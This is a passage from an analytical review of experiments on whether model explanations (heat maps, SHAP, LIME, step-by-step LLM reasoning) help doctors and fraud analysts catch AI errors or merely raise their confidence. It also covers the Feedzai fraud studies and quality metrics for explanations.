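The surgeons were only as accurate as the model. A useful explanation would have let them catch some of its mistakes and clearly outperform it. But at 88% accuracy, the model would be wrong on only about three scans in 25, so each surgeon had few mistakes to catch.

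### Where intensive-care doctors look

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded what 19 intensive-care doctors looked at when they received safe or unsafe treatment advice. In a simulation suite, each doctor examined a mannequin with sepsis and told a nurse how much fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation from a fictional AI system, with four explanations beside it. The doctor could keep or change the doses.

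| Average number of times the gaze settled | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each explanation | 75 | 94 |

Doctors looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The small increase for the explanations could be due to chance, and the researchers say they had too few participants to detect a real increase.

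The doctors seemed to reject the unsafe advice on noradrenaline. Their final doses were 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from it on average, compared with 0.04 for safe advice. For fluid, they ended up about as close to the unsafe recommendation (155 ml an hour) as to the safe one (171), possibly because doctors disagree much more about fluid than about noradrenaline. Before they saw any advice, their fluid doses differed from the group's average by 217 ml an hour, while their noradrenaline doses differed by only 0.04 micrograms. Doctors can spot a bad recommendation without an explanation if they already have a firm idea of the right dose, but they may miss it otherwise.

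The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. A researcher who had only asked for ratings would have concluded that the explanations were working well.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can put its reasons in words, whereas a heat map leaves the doctor to work out what the model found. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to write down a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

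| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points (95% interval) | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

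The step-by-step format clearly did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with the step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't, and one case can change accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. They found no significant effect of the reasoning, but noted that this selection removes the cases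 in which the format mattered most. In a separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis.

The result for the ranked list is the most worrying. Doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, but the list seems to have made them more likely to do so. Radiologists also followed the diagnosis about as often when the written explanation was wrong as when it was correct, so they were apparently not checking the reasons closely.

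### What 51 imaging studies measured

Ud Din and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2025 in which health professionals evaluated explanations of an imaging model. They found 51, with a median of 10 participants. After adjusting for sample size, they rated 31 as having a high risk of bias and only eight as low. The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
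|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Preference for a type of explanation | 18 | 14 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

Clinicians rate explanations well, but explanations do badly in the very few tests that researchers have run with wrong advice. In one of those six tests, Bergomi and colleagues (2025) found that ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on cases chosen because it had misclassified them.

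The better studies are also less favourable. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, and the clinicians became less accurate as the detail increased. Carlile and colleagues (2020) put a model with heat maps into a working emergency department to help diagnose COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but the review reports that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

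The review does not include Jabbour and colleagues' trial, which had 457 participants, compared with 861 in the review's 51 studies combined. Adding it would strengthen the pattern, as would adding an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), which the reviewers left out of their main analysis because people had drawn the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numbers reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

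### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, had already argued that doctors should not rely on explanations to judge a model's output for an individual patient. A heat map shows which regions of an image influenced the output, but not which features in those regions mattered. Doctors have to guess, and they usually assume the model used the features they would have used themselves. The paper recommended thorough testing on data from inside and outside the hospital as a more direct way to make models safe, and warned against requiring explanations. It still supported using explanations to develop and audit models.

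Jabbour and colleagues' results support them on the individual patient, and Jabbour and colleagues also call for careful validation to find biased behaviour before release. That validation has to check accuracy within the relevant groups of patients. Suppose a hospital tests the biased pneumonia model on 1,000 patients. The model is right for 720 of the 800 patients under 80, and it reports pneumonia in all 200 patients aged 80 or over, of whom 60 have it. Its accuracy is 78% overall, which might be acceptable, but only 30% among the older patients, which would not be. A tester would find this problem only by splitting the results by age.

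Another alternative is to use the model only for cases it can classify with high confidence. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with a model that reads chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The model did better on easy X-rays and physicians did better on difficult ones. A system in which the model read first and passed uncertain cases to a physician did better than either alone. Such a system doesn't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, so it would not have helped with the biased pneumonia model, which always gave patients over 80 a high likelihood of pneumonia.

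The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that testing and inspection catch different faults. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have passed any test on patients who received the same care, and people found the fault by reading a rule. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of another model, which Deasy and colleagues built to predict deaths in intensive care from many variables. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The model could be accurate while priests kept the same habits and fail when those habits changed. The same article describes how DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other methods to examine models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays.

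The priest fault was easy to notice because "priest's visit" was a named column in the data. An image model has no column called "bone density" or "filter", which is probably one reason inspection has worked better for tables than for images. People also found the asthma and priest faults while examining the model as a whole, with time to think, and not while making a decision about one patient. This is the use of explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

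A second reply is that heat maps are a poor representative of explanations in general. Ud Din and colleagues find more promise in methods that make the doctor compare alternatives. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a 2025 study, the same group gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the advice. Hamm and colleagues (2023) explained a prostate cancer model in terms of clinical features that radiologists already use, and seven radiologists scored scans more accurately. Heat maps did not help with prostate scans in two other studies.

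These are the only two positive results among the six tests of protection against wrong advice, counting both of Cabitza's studies. They come from one research group and had 26 participants in total. The largest experiment in favour of comparisons tested 118 people who were not medical experts. The intensive-care doctors in the eye-tracking study rated similar training cases the least useful of their four explanations, at 1.4 out of 4. A trial the size of Jabbour and colleagues', with the same biased models but similar cases in place of heat maps, would be a much better test.

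## Fraud analysts working with and without explanations

Most of the clinicians in those experiments judged test cases with a model they had never used. Fraud analysts are easier to study doing their real job, because they review recorded payments on a screen and the merchant usually learns later which ones were fraudulent. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, has taken part in a series of such studies.

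### Three analysts and a working fraud model

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional analysts who already used the fraud detection system. A random forest gave each of an online retailer's payments a risk score, and the analysts accepted or declined the payments whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range. The researchers picked 1,300 such payments from November 2019, half of them fraudulent.

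The analysts worked in three stages. First they saw only the payment's details and history, then the same data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which explains tree models.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
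|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Adding the score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but apparently no more accurate than guessing. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 10% level the researchers had chosen but not at the usual 5%. With explanations, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher than with the score alone, but none of these differences was significant. Pooled across the three explanation methods, accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% for the score alone. If every decision were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

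The analysts always went through the stages in the same order, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed. The three explanation methods also gave different reasons for the same payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME was the most repetitive, with one feature appearing in 90% of its explanations, and the analysts rated it the least helpful for deciding quickly.

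### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Three years later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues published a second experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2024). They used 500 new payments for each condition and kept the fraud rate at its real level of 15%. The analysts could now escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

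The researchers added two placebo conditions, one highlighting random features and the other highlighting irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. They also kept the score-only condition. They point out that a 2018 trial of SHAP with five anaesthetists had no such condition. That trial compared doctors who had both warnings and explanations with doctors who had neither, so the warnings alone could have produced the benefit.

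Their main change was to measure mistakes in money. They assumed that a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400 to the retailer, because the customer will probably return. Declining it costs $80 on average, since many customers pay another way and few leave for good. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, including fees and the further fraud it attracts. With these values, their measure, called percent dollar regret, is

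$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{legitimate value declined} + 3 \times \text{fraudulent value approved}}{4 \times \text{total legitimate value}}$$

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
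| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here. An analyst who approved everything would catch no fraud but still be 85% accurate, more than in any condition in the table. If all purchases had the same value, that analyst's regret would be (15 × 300) / (85 × 400), or about 13%, worse than in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret, because analysts who saw it declined fewer legitimate payments but missed more fraud than with the score alone.

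The score again made the analysts faster, by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from a 3.7 percentage point drop in the escalation rate, because the researchers counted each escalation as an extra 600 seconds. The analysts' own work on each payment sped up by only about 6 seconds.

The explanations did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. Placebo explanations, which showed random features, did about as well as real ones, which suggests that the analysts got little from the content. But the analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

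The explanations made the analysts more certain. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score, and adding explanations raised this by more than 10 percentage points. The placebos did not have this effect, even though the analysts had the most practice by the time they saw them, so practice can't be the whole reason for the rise. The extra certainty did not lead the analysts to escalate fewer payments.

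The experiment had only 500 payments in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between SHAP and the score alone is roughly −5 to +4 points, assuming the payments are independent. The three analysts also can't represent all fraud analysts, although they were the only ones available for this system. According to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), they had to fit the reviews around their normal work.

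Afterwards, the analysts asked for context, such as how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also wanted the software to use the explanation to rearrange the screen so that relevant information was easier to find. Neither the 2021 nor the 2024 experiment tested this use of explanations.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from the earlier one and say that the first team attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But that team's 2021 paper doesn't report such a gain over the score alone. Neither experiment found a significant improvement in accuracy when explanations were added to the score.

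The real disagreement is about the score, which seemed to lower accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2024. The fraud rate explains part of this. Accuracy is an average over fraudulent and legitimate payments, so it depends on how many there are of each:

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times \text{share of fraud caught} + (1-q) \times \text{share of legitimate payments accepted}$$

Here q is the share of payments that are fraudulent. Changing q from 0.5 to the real fraud rate of 0.15 shows how accurate the analysts would have been in 2021 if they had behaved the same way.

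| What the analysts saw | 2021, half fraud | 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | 2024, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

The 2021 paper reported, as one of its main findings, that analysts were most accurate with the data alone. At a 15% fraud rate, they would have been more accurate with any of the three explanation methods, so the original result came from the artificial mix of payments. After adjusting for the fraud rate, the two experiments' results are within 3 points of each other in every condition except score-only, where they differ by 10 points.

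That condition had only 200 payments in 2021, about half of them legitimate, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result substantially. If the result was due to chance, so was part of the apparent benefit of explanations over the score in 2021, because the comparison was with unusually poor performance. The analysts had also gained experience by the second experiment, and they could avoid some of the hardest decisions by escalating them.

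### Simulated analysts and ratings from 0 to 4

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried replacing analysts with a model because working analysts have little time to spare. They trained random forests to detect fraud from the same information the analysts had seen: the payment's 112 features, the score and, in three of the four versions, an explanation. They trained each forest on 1,000 payments and tested it on another 500.

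| Information given to the simulated analyst | Regret (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% (4.7 to 12.7) |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4 to 8.7) |
| With SHAP | 8.1% (5.2 to 10.5) |
| With LIME | 10.3% (6.1 to 13.1) |

The explanations did not significantly improve the simulated analysts' decisions, and they had not improved the real analysts' decisions either. Martin and colleagues take this agreement as early evidence that simulations can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. However, a simulated analyst can use all 112 features at once. The simulation therefore tests whether an explanation adds information, while the main hope for human analysts is that an explanation will help them notice information they already have. The simulated analysts also predicted the real analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud score did.

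The same work suggests that LIME's explanations may not have caused the high regret in the 2024 experiment. The fraud model on its own had a regret of 16.4% on the payments shown with LIME, compared with 10.2% on those shown with TreeInterpreter and 10.9% on those shown with SHAP. The intervals overlap, but the LIME payments may have been harder to judge or more expensive to get wrong.

The researchers then removed the payment data and gave the simulated analysts only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed for TreeInterpreter (7.2%), so six features did almost as well as 112. It rose to 9.7% for SHAP and 15.2% for LIME. Human analysts might therefore be able to work from a much shorter screen, provided the six features were ones they would want to see.

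To check this, three analysts from the earlier experiment rated every feature from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important) for each possible reason to consider a payment fraudulent or legitimate. An address feature, for example, might get a 4 if the reason was a suspicious address and a 0 otherwise. An explanation's score is the average rating of its features:

$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{6 \times 3}\sum_{\text{analysts}}\;\sum_{\text{features}} \text{rating}$$

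An analyst who rates the six features 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributes an average of 13/6, or about 2.2. The researchers then averaged the match over all payments.

| Method | Match when the reasons point to fraud | Match when they point to a legitimate payment |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 2.21 | 1.28 |
| SHAP | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| LIME | 2.05 | 1.22 |

This measures plausibility, like the comparison with Tinubu's credit analysts, but it takes into account why a particular payment looks suspicious. A score of 2.2 out of 4 is hard to judge because the researchers did not score randomly chosen features for comparison. When a payment had several possible reasons for suspicion, they used whichever gave the highest match, which raises every method's score. The differences between methods on fraud are within the margin of error.

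The analysts attributed the low scores on legitimate payments to all features mattering about equally when nothing is wrong. An analyst clears a payment by finding no problem anywhere, and a list of six features can't show that the other 106 are fine. This is a good reason to show analysts the payment data, even if a simulated analyst can manage without it.

TreeInterpreter matched the analysts' ratings best, but it did not help them make better decisions in the 2024 experiment. An experienced analyst would probably have looked at the highlighted features anyway.

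### Eight ways to fill in a missing feature

The first two experiments used a single version of SHAP. In their 2026 audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions, which share the Shapley formula and differ only in what they substitute for features treated as unknown. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that this choice of substitute, rather than the use of Shapley values itself, causes SHAP's known faults.

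Suppose the missing feature is the amount of a purchase:

| Version | What replaces the missing amount |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | $0 |
| Mean baseline | The average amount |
| Uniform | Any amount within a fixed range, all equally likely |
| Marginal | The amount from a random purchase, which also supplies any other missing features |
| Joint-marginal | The amount from a random purchase, with every other missing feature drawn separately |
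| Conditional | The amount from purchases that resemble this one on the known features |
| Counterfactual | The amount from an altered copy of this purchase that would get a different decision |
| Filtered conditional | The amount from purchases whose risk scores fall in a chosen range |

The marginal version is the interventional one described earlier, and the conditional version is the observational one. The filtered conditional version resembles the CFPB's comparison with applicants who barely passed, because both define the comparison group by score.

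Correctly calculated explanations can contradict each other if they use different baselines. Suppose a linear model adds 1 point of risk for every $100 spent, and someone spends $900. With a baseline of zero, the amount contributes +9 points. If the average purchase is $100, the mean baseline gives +8. If replacement values are drawn uniformly from $0 to $5,000, their average is $2,500, so the amount contributes −16 and appears to be a reason to trust the purchase.

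Standard software calculates these versions in different ways, which could itself affect the results. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values for all eight. They describe the estimates as highly faithful, but the networks identified the correct top feature only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six.

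### More confidence without a measurable gain in accuracy

In the audit, 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets. Only one dataset involved fraud, and the others covered maternal health, German consumer credit, home-equity credit and income. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the rest knew a lot about machine learning, so the results mostly describe technically skilled people working outside their own field.

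For each case, participants saw a model's risk score, the data and usually a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. Cases without an explanation served as the control. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They did not know which version they were seeing.

The results are odds ratios, adjusted for differences between cases and between people. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means an improvement over no explanation. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation. The 95% intervals here are calculated from the published standard errors.

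| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | **1.58** (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | **1.55** (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | **1.49** (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
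| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but the intervals are wide. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the joint-marginal version would run from 71% to 84%, and a gain of 9 points would matter to a bank. The interval for the marginal version would run from 61% to 77%, so it could lower accuracy by as much as 14 points. The audit therefore shows that none of the eight versions had a dramatic effect on accuracy, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects.

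The effect on confidence is clearer for three versions. If participants felt strongly confident about 40% of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 51%. These three results would remain significant after correcting for testing eight versions at once, but the result for the filtered version would not.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently" increased confidence. All eight estimates are above 1, but for half of the versions the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The estimates also share the same control cases, so if people happened to be unusually hesitant on those, every version would look better than it was.

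The networks' estimates were least accurate for the conditional and counterfactual versions, which are two of the three that clearly raised confidence. Participants shown these versions may often have seen the wrong feature at the top of the chart, by that version's own definition, and still felt surer of their decision. The rise in confidence may therefore come partly from the networks' errors rather than from the way these versions fill in missing features.

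Clarity and confidence were not closely related. The joint-marginal version was the clearest but did not significantly raise confidence. The researchers suggest that its simple logic may be easier to follow. However, it breaks every link between the missing features, so it is more likely than the marginal version to produce profiles of people who could not exist. Participants often found the filtered version confusing, which is less convenient for lenders because that version is the closest of the eight to one of the CFPB's own methods.

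Participants' confidence depended more on the case than on the explanation. They were much less confident when the model's score was ambiguous (odds ratio 0.44 for model uncertainty). *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting the course of business processes, in which none of three kinds of explanation significantly changed confidence. The rise in confidence in the fraud experiments may therefore depend on the task or on how the explanation looks.

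### A warning of automation bias, not a measurement

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a severe risk of automation bias. Their results give reason to worry about this, but don't show whether explanations made people follow the model more often when it was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues could measure that in clinicians because they knew when the advice was biased.

Average accuracy can't settle the question. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and an explanation makes people follow it more often:

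| | Follow the model without an explanation | Follow it with one | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80% of cases) | 80% | 85% | +4 points |
| Model wrong (20% of cases) | 40% | 60% | −4 points |

Overall accuracy stays at 76%, but people now follow 50% more wrong predictions. The audit would produce the same results if explanations made people feel better without changing their decisions. That would be a milder problem, though a confident analyst may be less likely to escalate a case or question the model later.

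The researchers recorded each model prediction and each decision and released measurements from the study, so someone could check whether participants followed wrong predictions more often when they had an explanation. The audit does show that people were far less likely to be right when the model was badly wrong (odds ratio 0.19). This is probably partly because they relied on the score, but cases that a model gets wrong also tend to be hard for people.

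Feedzai employed six of the 2021 paper's seven authors, four of the nine in 2024 and five of the seven in 2026. Feedzai sells fraud software and has little to gain from reporting that explanations don't help, which makes those findings more believable. It has more to gain from the finding that the risk score makes analysts faster, so an independent test of that finding would be more valuable.

### Quality metrics that do not predict what people think

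Developers usually choose an explanation method by calculating quality metrics, which is much cheaper than running an experiment with people. One metric, deletion, removes features from most to least important and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. If the explanation ranks the features correctly, this should happen early. Another metric measures how much an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly.

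Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. The audit divides the sum of the absolute Shapley values by the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_j |\phi_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \phi_j^2}}$$

An explanation that gives one feature 10 points and three others none has a ratio of 10/10 = 1. One that gives four features 5 points each has a ratio of 20/10 = 2. A lower ratio means a sparser explanation, which developers generally assume people will find easier to use.

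Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether such metrics predicted participants' ratings, controlling for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. This may be because the chart always showed four features. If one bar is long and the other three are tiny, the reader sees only one real reason for the score, while four long bars look like strong evidence.

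The two kinds of evaluation gave very different results for the filtered conditional version. It was the sparsest of the eight versions and did best on insertion, a test that adds features back and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers. But it was also among the versions participants were most likely to call confusing.

The researchers advise developers to use the metrics for debugging, not as a substitute for testing with people. That advice is sensible, but a metric can be useful without predicting confidence. Deletion is meant to measure faithfulness, and a faithful explanation of a bad prediction should make an analyst less confident. If a metric scored explanations higher for raising confidence, the versions that worry the researchers most would score well.

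Knowing whether any metric predicts better decisions would be more useful. The audit provided little evidence on this because no version measurably changed accuracy, so there was hardly any improvement to predict. A future experiment could include payments that the model has scored wrongly because of a known fault, with explanations that reveal the fault in some cases and hide it in others. Researchers could then check which metrics distinguish the two kinds of explanation, and whether the analysts can.
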